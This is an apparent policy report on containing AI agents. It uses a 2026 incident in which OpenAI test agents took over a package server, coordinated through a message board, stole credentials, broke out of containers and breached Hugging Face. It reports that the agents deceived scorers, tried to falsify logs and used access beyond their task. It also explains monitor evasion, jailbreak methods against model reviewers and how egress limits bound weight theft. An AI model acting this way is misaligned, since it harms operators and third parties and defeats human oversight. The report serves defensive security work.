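A second model can check requests without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, an "auto-review" mode has another model examine actions that need elevated permissions before they run, and either block risky ones or ask the user to confirm them. The agents in the July attack ran without this protection. OpenAI later tested auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

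This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested its own product and calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged, which determines how often a person would have to step in. The agents didn't know about this reviewer and might have disguised their requests if they had. Many were already trying to deceive an automated scorer. Auto-review could also miss the early stages, because it checks actions that need elevated permissions, and the agents left their first messages with a login they already had.

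NVIDIA's team is more sceptical of model-based reviewers, which it found offer only limited protection against a determined person. Testers got past safeguards by claiming to be administrators, moving towards a forbidden request in small steps, or hiding an attack in an ordinary task such as installing a package. The team advises enforcing controls outside the model. NVIDIA sells software for confining agents, but this advice doesn't depend on that product.

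OpenAI and NVIDIA report different results for written instructions because they looked at different situations. OpenAI found that when nobody is trying to mislead agents, giving them its production tools and instructions could make them more than a hundred times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. NVIDIA says that testers who try to mislead a model routinely defeat its instructions to avoid risky behaviour. An agent on a cluster faces both situations, since it may overstep while pursuing its own task or read a file that an attacker has written.

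Model review is therefore a useful extra check on actions that an agent's role has to allow, but a poor substitute for a narrower role. Suppose a reviewer blocks 95% of dangerous requests and each of 1,200 agents makes one. About 60 will get through, and in July one agent's success was often enough for the rest. If the role doesn't permit the action, the cluster rejects all 1,200 requests, unless an agent finds a flaw or a credential with more permissions.

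## Outbound traffic, detection and shutdown

An agent that finds a powerful credential still needs a way to send out whatever it steals. Operators therefore limit and monitor egress, the traffic that leaves a machine, cluster or sandbox. If an agent gets past these limits, someone has to notice and stop it. OpenAI had trouble with both in July 2026.

### How operators limit egress

The safest starting point is to block all outbound traffic and then permit particular destinations. An agent that needs only a model's API and a package repository, for example, can be allowed to reach only those two. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it has set its computing clusters to block everything by default.

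Permitted requests often go through a proxy, a server that makes the outside connection on the agent's behalf. The proxy checks each address against the approved list, refuses anything that isn't on it and keeps a record. But an approved address may give an agent access to more of the internet than the operator expects. OpenAI reports that in May 2026 agents used a web cache the company had provided to set up a relay on Hugging Face, where users can host their own applications. They then sent a Google search through the relay.

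Enforcing outbound traffic rules in more than one place helps restrict an agent that escapes its sandbox. OpenAI now enforces them at both the sandbox and the cluster. This works only if the agent can't edit the rules. An agent with root on a host can change a firewall that runs there, and one with a stolen cloud credential may be able to change a firewall that runs elsewhere. After agents used stolen cloud credentials to create load balancers on 19 July, OpenAI blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. It says it has also added controls that prevent workloads from opening new outbound paths.

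### A permitted service with its own way out

For OpenAI's test agents, "no internet access" meant that their containers couldn't connect to outside addresses, but the package server they were allowed to use could connect to them. OpenAI had introduced the server partly to reduce direct outside access.

An operator can look for such chains by listing every service a workload can reach, then everything those services can reach, and so on until the list stops growing. Suppose a sandbox can reach a package server, a log collector and a licence server. If any of them can open outside connections, a single flaw may be enough to give the sandbox access to the internet. In a safer design, a separate machine downloads and checks packages in advance, and the package server that agents use has no outside connection. However, agents then have to wait when they need a package nobody has approved.

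OpenAI has adopted much of this principle. It now bars high-risk workloads from indirect as well as direct internet access and lets them use only a cached service. Other research workloads can be given access to live pages case by case. The cached service needs as much scrutiny as the package server did, because agents can reach it too.

Sometimes a sandbox is open to the internet from the start. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but someone had left it open by mistake. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

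Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also asks them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that is wrongly told it has no internet access may treat real systems as part of the exercise.

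### How long it takes to copy a model

Model weights are so large that an operator can protect them by limiting the speed of outbound traffic. One trillion parameters at one byte each come to 8 × 10^12 bits. Dividing this number by the connection speed gives the time needed to copy the weights. The last two columns of the table assume, for illustration, that a thief first compresses the files.

| Outbound speed | Full size | Compressed to a quarter | Compressed to a sixteenth |
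|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days | 5.8 days |

A company that runs a compressed model needs decompression to take little compute, because it decompresses the weights during normal use. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that a thief can accept decompression that takes much more compute, and so can compress the weights much further. The paper concludes that thefts that would once have taken months may be feasible in days. Operators should therefore base their limits on the smallest size to which someone might compress the weights.

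Even a limit of 1 Mbit/s only delays the theft of a model's weights. The delay is useful if somebody notices the theft in time, but the response can be slow. OpenAI, for example, took about seven weeks to shut down its agents' message board. A thief who gets only half the weights probably can't run the model, but may be able to come back for the rest, so the operator should also limit the total data sent over several months.

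Bandwidth limits do little to protect smaller secrets. If each of the 956 passwords and keys that agents read at OpenAI took up one kilobyte, the whole set would pass through a 1 Mbit/s connection in about eight seconds. At that speed, a 731 MB private benchmark file, which agents took from a Hugging Face user's account, would need about 1.6 hours.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposes capping the total data that can leave the servers that run a model for customers. If the cap were low enough, the weights couldn't get out even if an attacker completely controlled those servers. Legitimate traffic makes it hard to set the cap that low. The approach depends on customers' normal traffic being roughly as large as the weights or smaller, which the paper describes as reasonably likely for a laboratory's most capable model.

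A very busy service might not meet that condition. If it sent customers a million tokens a second at four bytes each, it would need 32 Mbit/s, enough to carry the trillion-parameter model out in about three days. The company also has to copy the weights between its own data centres. It could send those copies over a separate route to named destinations and require a second person to approve each transfer, so that the limit on other traffic can stay low.

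Another approach is to check the replies sent to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates how likely the stated model is to have produced each token of a reply. These estimates put an upper bound on how much other information the replies could contain. The method is meant to counter an attacker who has taken over the software that runs the model, and doesn't help if the model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

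### Anthropic's egress limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in *Activating ASL-3 protections*. ASL-3 is the company's name for a stricter set of safeguards, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4. The controls limited the flow of data out of the environments that held model weights, so that an attempted theft would show up as unusual traffic that security systems could block. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to take the weights undetected, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of its network.

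In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put egress limits first among ten notable controls and described its model weights as "multi-terabyte". At two terabytes, all the copying times in the table would double. The August edition still includes the limits, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but Anthropic has removed caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version without identifying which six. These accounts don't give a transfer speed either, so outsiders can't tell whether an intruder would need hours or months to copy a model.

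The February report also says the protections aren't meant to stop states with novel attacks, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. An AI agent that runs experiments on such a system has much the same access. Anthropic assesses the risk from its own models separately, but it's unclear how well controls built for weaker attackers would work against an agent already inside the cluster.

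Anthropic has since added to the bandwidth limits. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported on 19 October that, besides the default block on outbound traffic, the company had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. It had also tried running its main workloads in isolated environments and planned to move some of the systems that serve its models into such environments soon. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. The prototypes mainly tested how much they would reduce productivity and didn't include matching physical security. Anthropic also added goals for data-centre and platform security, with a target date of 1 July 2027, because it is building more of its own data centres and using more bare metal.

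### Why monitoring belongs outside the machine

An agent with root can disable a monitor on its own host or feed it false data, so an operator also needs records from equipment elsewhere on the network. That equipment records less, often only the size and destination of encrypted traffic, but root on the host doesn't let the agent change those records. The host should send its reports to a separate store where entries can be added but not changed, and the operator should treat it as an alarm if a host suddenly stops reporting.

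Some evidence suggests that separate records help. OpenAI says that it observed agents trying to falsify the record of their actions, and that none of these attempts affected the logs its graders and monitors received. The monitoring system's credentials need the same separation, which OpenAI's sensor credentials lacked on 19 July.

Monitoring also has to cover the agents in the first place. ai.rud.is describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging that employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and people found out when one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company later expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier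 agents.

Monitoring more activity gives people more to review. In February, Anthropic had a model check a sample of the code edits and commands that staff ran through its coding tool. The model raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher reviewed about 20 transcripts. By August, about 50 needed manual review. In a pilot test, the first model had caught 91% of 187 artificial attack scenarios, which is encouraging, but it checked actions only after they happened, so it couldn't stop an attack in progress.

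### What OpenAI saw, and what it did

At OpenAI in 2026, nobody saw what the agents were doing in some cases, and in others people saw it and let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* likewise reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. The table sorts the main events, with times in UTC.

| Date | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|
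| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules | Acting: OpenAI records no response |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator control of the package server, which responders discovered nine days later | Seeing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the evaluation, which continued | Acting |
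| 5 July | After the server broke down, responders found the compromise and took the server offline | Acting fully: cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Seeing: OpenAI records no alert of its own |
| 19 July | An alert came at 12:03, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37 | Acting quickly |

The inaction in May may have done harm. According to Willison, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June that could use the package server and read the messages earlier agents had left there. OpenAI says the research agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the first board existed.

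The clearest failure to act came after the alert of 27 June about a scan of the research network. The responders correctly found that agents in a hacking evaluation were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. They may have thought that agents in a hacking test were supposed to do this. By then agents had controlled the server for less than a day. Stopping that run might not have prevented the July attack, which came from later runs, but a fuller investigation could have uncovered the agents' administrator accounts a week earlier.

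On 5 July the responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a full compromise. They preserved the server's storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. But the incident response leaders did not yet understand why the message board mattered. OpenAI repaired the server and let agents use it again without dealing with their use of it to work together. The rebuilt server was online by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI's logs show three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through it less than 12 hours later. OpenAI doesn't say whether anybody noticed them at the time.

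Much of the damage on 19 July came after the monitoring tool raised an alert. Agents read the 956 passwords and keys at 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, and broke out to the host later. The alert was vague, concerning unusual calls to the identity management system, and connecting it with the evaluation took time. The investigation lasted five and a half hours, which might be reasonable for a human intruder but was long enough for these agents to take over a cluster.

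### Paging and pausing

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' chains of thought and actions, aiming to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

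The pause rule is probably the most valuable change because it reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff let an evaluation continue after confirming that the suspicious activity was real. Under the new rule they should have paused it, unless they classed the activity as a false alarm because the evaluation was itself a hacking test. On 19 July, the two half-hour periods would have ended at 13:03, well before the agents read the stored passwords. This assumes that OpenAI would have considered a vague alert about identity calls severe enough to page someone.

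False alarms will sometimes stop useful work. If a training run uses 10,000 GPUs at an assumed $3 an hour each, a one-hour pause costs $30,000 and loses any progress since the last save. That is a modest cost for a real warning, but several false alarms a day could become expensive. OpenAI hasn't published a false-alarm rate.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The timing is plausible, because agents reached the internet on 8 July and got root in a virtual machine on 9 July, both more than a day before the break-in. The agents also wrote very openly about their attempts at deception, which would have made them easier to catch. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve its monitors, and no outsider has confirmed it. The estimate also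 covers only whether OpenAI would have noticed the problem, not whether it would have stopped it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and didn't prevent it.

Anthropic relies less on the person on call. In its own test environments, a classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, the system blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic uses a similar classifier in its higher-risk training environments. It hasn't published an error rate either. Automatic blocking suits agents that can do serious harm within an hour, but paging a human is still useful for activity that looks suspicious only when someone considers several events together.

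### Stopping and rebuilding

Stopping a single agent achieves little if hundreds of others are running the same task. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt every workload of a given type, every agent of a given kind, or every run of a particular evaluation. In July it had to shut down workloads piecemeal. It began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked new ones the next day. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the family of research models involved was shut down, but they later identified one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

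A halt command therefore needs a complete list of what is running and where. Anthropic is working to keep similar central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027 and to use AI to search them for signs of trouble.

An agent's changes remain after it is shut down. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed six pods that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. An administrator account that an agent had created at 16:48 on 19 July remained until 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after OpenAI began stopping the runs. Anyone with its password could have used it until then.

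Rebuilding is safer than trying to find every such change, if the operator starts from clean copies and doesn't restore contaminated data. OpenAI reinstalled the worker nodes it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the cluster and the storage systems. Rebuilding the storage was important because the agents of 19 July had got their signing key from files left on the package server. On bare metal, the firmware needs the same care, and customers who rent the machines may need the provider's help.

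## Rules and proposals for limiting permissions

Most of the limits OpenAI and Anthropic placed on their own agents in 2026 were voluntary. The main laws on advanced AI require a company to write down how it manages risk, protect its model weights and report serious incidents, but they don't specify what its AI systems may control inside its clusters. The most specific advice on agents' permissions comes from three US agencies, and companies don't have to follow it.

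### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't define "adequate", and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign as one way to show they comply.

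The code's security measures deal mainly with theft. Signatories must state which attackers they are defending against, encrypt unreleased weights and restrict who can reach them. But the code also treats the model as a possible insider that might copy out its own weights or sabotage the company's work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the code and California's law, takes the same approach. Its entry on insider threats covers staff screening and monitoring, and states that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default". This limits the AI system itself, but only at the lowest level of access. The framework doesn't specify when an agent may administer a cluster.

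California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders. It must also cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. An agent with cluster-admin rights could often switch that oversight off, so this clause comes close to regulating an agent's access. But the developer decides how much access is acceptable, and the law mostly just requires it to follow the limits it sets.

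An agent could take over a whole cluster without coming near the harm thresholds in OpenAI's frameworks. OpenAI's framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The company's older *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

SB 53 also requires developers to report some incidents that hurt nobody, including those in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. In July 2026, during a test of hacking rather than deception, OpenAI's agents studied ways to falsify records of their own actions, so the incident arguably qualifies. A company could argue that the risk of catastrophe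 hadn't materially increased.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, broadly follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Both states regulate what a company discloses about its controls much more than the controls themselves.

Congress has been slower. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. A kill switch would help after an agent had taken too much access, but wouldn't by itself limit the access it starts with.

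### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the accord as voluntary and the government's approach as light (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

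The first layer addresses AI systems' own conduct. Companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But the accord does not limit the access a company may intentionally give its models. A company could run every agent as cluster-admin and still keep its promise, as long as it monitored the agents and they used their access only as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

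Crowell & Moring also describes a presidential order from June that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before public release. Such a scheme could easily have missed the July agents, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the model mainly responsible was for internal use only.

### Official advice on agents' own access

The official document that deals most directly with an agent's permissions is a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 for companies that train and test highly capable agents. The practices cover what the agencies call control incidents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes these as cases in which agents take significant actions nobody told them to take and compromise the operator's rules or safeguards.

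The first practice applies least privilege to the agents. Operators should limit the agents' access to the information, systems and tools their tasks need, and allow network access only to listed destinations through a monitored gateway. They should pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. The agencies also recommend discarding infrastructure after one use. This would have helped at OpenAI, where agents reused what earlier agents had left on the package server.

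Training should start or resume only if senior leaders consider the risk acceptable, and operators should first check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. Companies should also use AI systems to test their controls, but only where an agent that exceeded its task couldn't harm critical systems.

The definition of a control incident leaves out agents that an attacker directs. Operation Snowball, in which a person used an agent against a telecommunications provider, wouldn't count, and neither would an agent hijacked by instructions hidden in a file. Least privilege would limit the damage in those cases too, so the narrow definition matters more for reporting than for prevention. The practices are aimed at training and evaluation, particularly of unreleased models with reduced safeguards. A company that lets a commercial agent repair its servers can use the advice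 but isn't its main audience.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the agencies' document refers to an earlier CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens, a weak point at Hugging Face.

NIST's 2024 guide to high-performance computing security focuses on intruders and on users who might reach each other's data, and it treats an AI agent as just another program. Two newer NIST projects deal with agents directly. In 2025 NIST proposed "control overlays" for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including single agents and groups of agents. In early 2026 its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. Private AI companies don't have to follow the overlays, which can list controls to consider but usually leave operators to decide whether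 an agent should have root on a physical host.

### What companies promise about internal use

Many AI companies have written their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve and dates the first to September 2023. These policies usually set capability thresholds and require stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. They developed mainly around the misuse of released models and the theft of model weights, and internal use has received more attention only recently.

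Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that employees sometimes use versions of a model that lack the public version's safeguards, and that models now write much of the code their developers run. A model could therefore bias research or hide poor results without escaping containment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that develops standards for controlling AI, compares the July incident to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't on board.

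OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get round oversight. It ranks the risk of losing control in three tiers. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its reasoning. A model in the third tier can act alone for long periods and gain resources while others are trying to stop it. The tiers, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, describe what a model can do but don't specify which permissions it may hold.

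OpenAI's other rules are more practical, and they do link a model's abilities to what it may access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires the strictest isolation for work that involves Astra models, models built for hacking, or any other cyber task. It also requires monitoring of training and tests with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

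In November, OpenAI divided a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation. Once employees start using the model for practical work, OpenAI gives it access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, and relies more on monitoring and the model's good behaviour. An agent may therefore get its most powerful legitimate access after OpenAI has removed the strongest barriers, which probably makes the review before internal deployment the most important of the company's checks.

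Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 so that large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research skills also need a safety case. Once a model becomes good enough at deception to undermine human control, the framework proposes monitoring its reasoning. But its recommendations on infrastructure security mainly concern theft of model weights. Anthropic also assesses the risk from its models separately from the security of their weights, although an agent on a research cluster is relevant to both.

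### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary in these policies comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research institute. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a company at that level should be able to stop from stealing its weights. The table gives RAND's rough upper limits on the attackers' resources for one operation.

| Security level | Attackers the company should usually stop | Resources for one operation |
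|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

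The levels have been influential because they give companies a common scale. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends protection roughly equivalent to SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model's abilities. But RAND's scale fits AI agents poorly. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's message board, as many as in a level-five operation, but they used it for less than a week, which is closer to the time a level-one attacker has. They also started inside the company's network, and an agent with root on a server that holds the weights has already passed most of the defences that the levels describe.

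Many of the measures would still help. RAND recommends keeping the weights on few systems, letting fewer people reach them and restricting what can leave the network, and a company can apply all of this to agents. At the highest level, SL5, RAND adds almost complete isolation. It judged in 2024 that companies couldn't reach SL5 without years of work and help from national security agencies. Researchers outside RAND have since formed an SL5 Task Force to work out the requirements in detail. Anthropic's trials of isolated environments in 2026 suggest that parts of SL5 are becoming practical.

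### Is established security practice enough?

Some security professionals think the 2026 incidents give little reason for new principles. A threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that the agents found the kind of weakness security teams have dealt with for decades. The manager recommends blocking network access by default, giving each workload its own short-lived credentials, separating tests from production systems and rehearsing how to stop and reverse an agent's actions.

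The record of the July attack supports much of this. The agents gained cluster-admin rights because Hugging Face had given one connector far too much power, and they broke out of a container on 19 July through a flaw for which a fix already existed. Both failures can be explained, and could have been prevented, without a new theory of AI.

But OpenAI knew the established practice. MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) describes an OpenAI design with least privilege, role-based permissions and approval by several people for access to sensitive resources. Two years later, the company's research workloads shared one login to a server with a route to the internet. A supporter of the design can fairly answer that OpenAI hadn't fully applied it, but full application is very hard to achieve if one of the richest companies in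 the field couldn't manage it.

After July, OpenAI cut most of its research systems' connections to the internet. Following a major security review, it deliberately kept some services connected for measurements, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, its test agents then found flaws in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. Keeping few connections and maintaining them well is established practice and still the best place to start, and it is probably enough for a weaker agent with a narrow task. With the most capable models, an operator also has to plan for flaws that nobody has found yet.

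### Should capable agents have separate hardware?

Dinaburg, who advises treating capable agents as an advanced persistent threat, explains why a virtual machine can't contain an agent perfectly. To be useful, it has to share resources with its host and let people exchange files with the agent, and it usually needs a network connection too. Each of these is a possible way out. Running agents on separate physical servers is a natural conclusion, though he doesn't prescribe it.

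In its design rules, OpenAI treats AI agents as possible attackers. It says its boundaries must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach" them, as quoted in IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. It still uses virtual machines, but it also cuts the whole training cluster off from the live internet.

The usual objection to physically disconnecting AI data centres is the burden it would impose. Adler told Fortune that research teams would have to live near data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify this, according to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. The same article quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who says sandboxing is harder than the public thinks but still a problem the company can solve.

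Adler's objection is strong against disconnecting every site, but much weaker against separate servers. A laboratory can reserve some machines for its riskiest agents, keep them in the same building and let researchers reach them through a controlled connection. The drawbacks are then mostly idle hardware and slower work. An agent on its own cluster can still falsify an evaluation or alter a training run there, so the cluster's logs and results need protection too. An agent that edits a web page doesn't need separate hardware, but it seems worth paying for when an agent has strong hacking skills and either runs as root or has its safeguards switched off.

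### Should access wait for a safety case?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The context matters for permissions because an argument that an agent is safe in a sealed sandbox doesn't show that the same agent is safe with cluster-admin permissions.

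Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguished four arguments that a developer might use. Suppose a laboratory wants to give an agent root on physical hosts so that it can repair drivers. The laboratory could argue that:

- the agent is unable to cause a catastrophe even with root
- the controls around it would stop it
- it could do great harm but can be trusted not to
- other AI systems, which the laboratory has reason to believe, judge it safe.

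The first argument is now difficult to make for the best models, because GPT-6 Astra took over a simulated company's research domain in AISI's tests. The third depends on evidence about behaviour, and Astra behaved very differently in OpenAI's tests and AISI's. The fourth assumes that the developer has already solved the problem for the AI adviser. For now, a laboratory would have to rely mostly on its controls, so the exact permissions are a central part of the case.

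OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers write a safety case before they begin reinforcement learning on a frontier model, the stage at which agents learn by attempting tasks with tools. Several senior managers would review it, and each could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. This would give people who want the run to go ahead a personal reason to look for problems.

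*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires every research job in which agents run to be linked to an approved safety case. Each job receives an identity number, which a central service checks before the model may produce more output. If the service fails, the model is not permitted to continue. This is a much stronger control than a document that nobody consults after signing it. But it controls only the model's output, so a program that an agent has already started, or an account it has created, could remain active after the model loses permission to run.

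The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. They therefore don't apply to an agent that repairs production servers, though OpenAI's November reviews may cover some of what they leave out. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure the plan would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

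A safety case forces a company to say in advance why an agent needs its access and what would stop it, and someone can later check whether this was true. Its main weakness is that everyone who judges it works for the company that wants to train the model.

### Should outsiders verify the limits?

In his September essay, Amodei proposed addressing this weakness by embedding outside evaluators within AI companies. Embedded evaluators can see whether a company follows its rules day to day, instead of seeing mainly what it has prepared for a visit.

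Outside testers have found flaws that developers missed. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found two new vulnerabilities. Its testers first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to attackers. They then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent could reach in that session and acted as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI's own staff might have dismissed the flaws when they still seemed useless.

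Outside evaluators can also cause accidents. The article on Lieu's site reports that a Meta model hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured its test environment. Anthropic's models also reached real systems from an outside company's test environment. Evaluators therefore need containment at least as good as the developer's, and each additional organisation with access to unreleased models is another place where containment can fail.

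Evaluators also have difficulty getting access to the information they need. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to leave the extent of the security compromise out of their investigation. To verify permissions, an evaluator would need to see the roles, the credentials and the records of their use, and have the right to publish at least a summary. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this secret, since a list of an AI laboratory's administrator accounts would be valuable to an attacker.

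A common standard would make the results easier to compare. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. If the companies write the standard and choose the auditor, outside verification could become a formality. Verification would be more convincing if a government or independent institute could choose the auditor and read the full report.

### What tight limits cost

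Strict limits on agents have slowed research. OpenAI says its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays". It paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then examined each type of work before letting it resume. In mid-August, many tasks that used Astra were still paused. OpenAI sensibly moved safety and alignment research to the secure systems first, which shows that the restrictions had delayed that research too.

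OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. A company whose agents occupied 5,000 GPUs would need roughly another 1,000 to monitor them. That is expensive, but a company whose agents have taken over one of its clusters would probably accept the expense.

Another objection is that restrictions could weaken defence more than attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and couldn't be distinguished from an attacker's. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The Forescout manager argues more generally that attackers can switch to another model when one refuses, but a small company's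 security team may not have an alternative ready.

Hugging Face says this isn't an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It recommends that defenders prepare their own capable model before an emergency. In December 2025, OpenAI announced another solution, a trusted-partner scheme that gives known security groups access to its latest models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. The scheme helps only defenders who have joined before they need it.

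The refusals are also a poor argument for giving agents wider permissions. Hugging Face had trouble with limits on what a model would discuss, whereas permissions limit what an agent's account can change. A defender can let a model read an entire attack log without giving it any rights over the cluster. The agent needs such rights only if the defender wants it to act, for example by revoking thousands of credentials faster than people could. A role that can revoke credentials but not create them would cover that case, if somebody sets it up before the attack.

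### Conditions for each rung of access

These positions overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest, and an operator can combine most of them. The proposals are most detailed for agents in sandboxes, where AI companies train and test their models. They are much less detailed for higher levels of access, where the conditions come mostly from general security advice.

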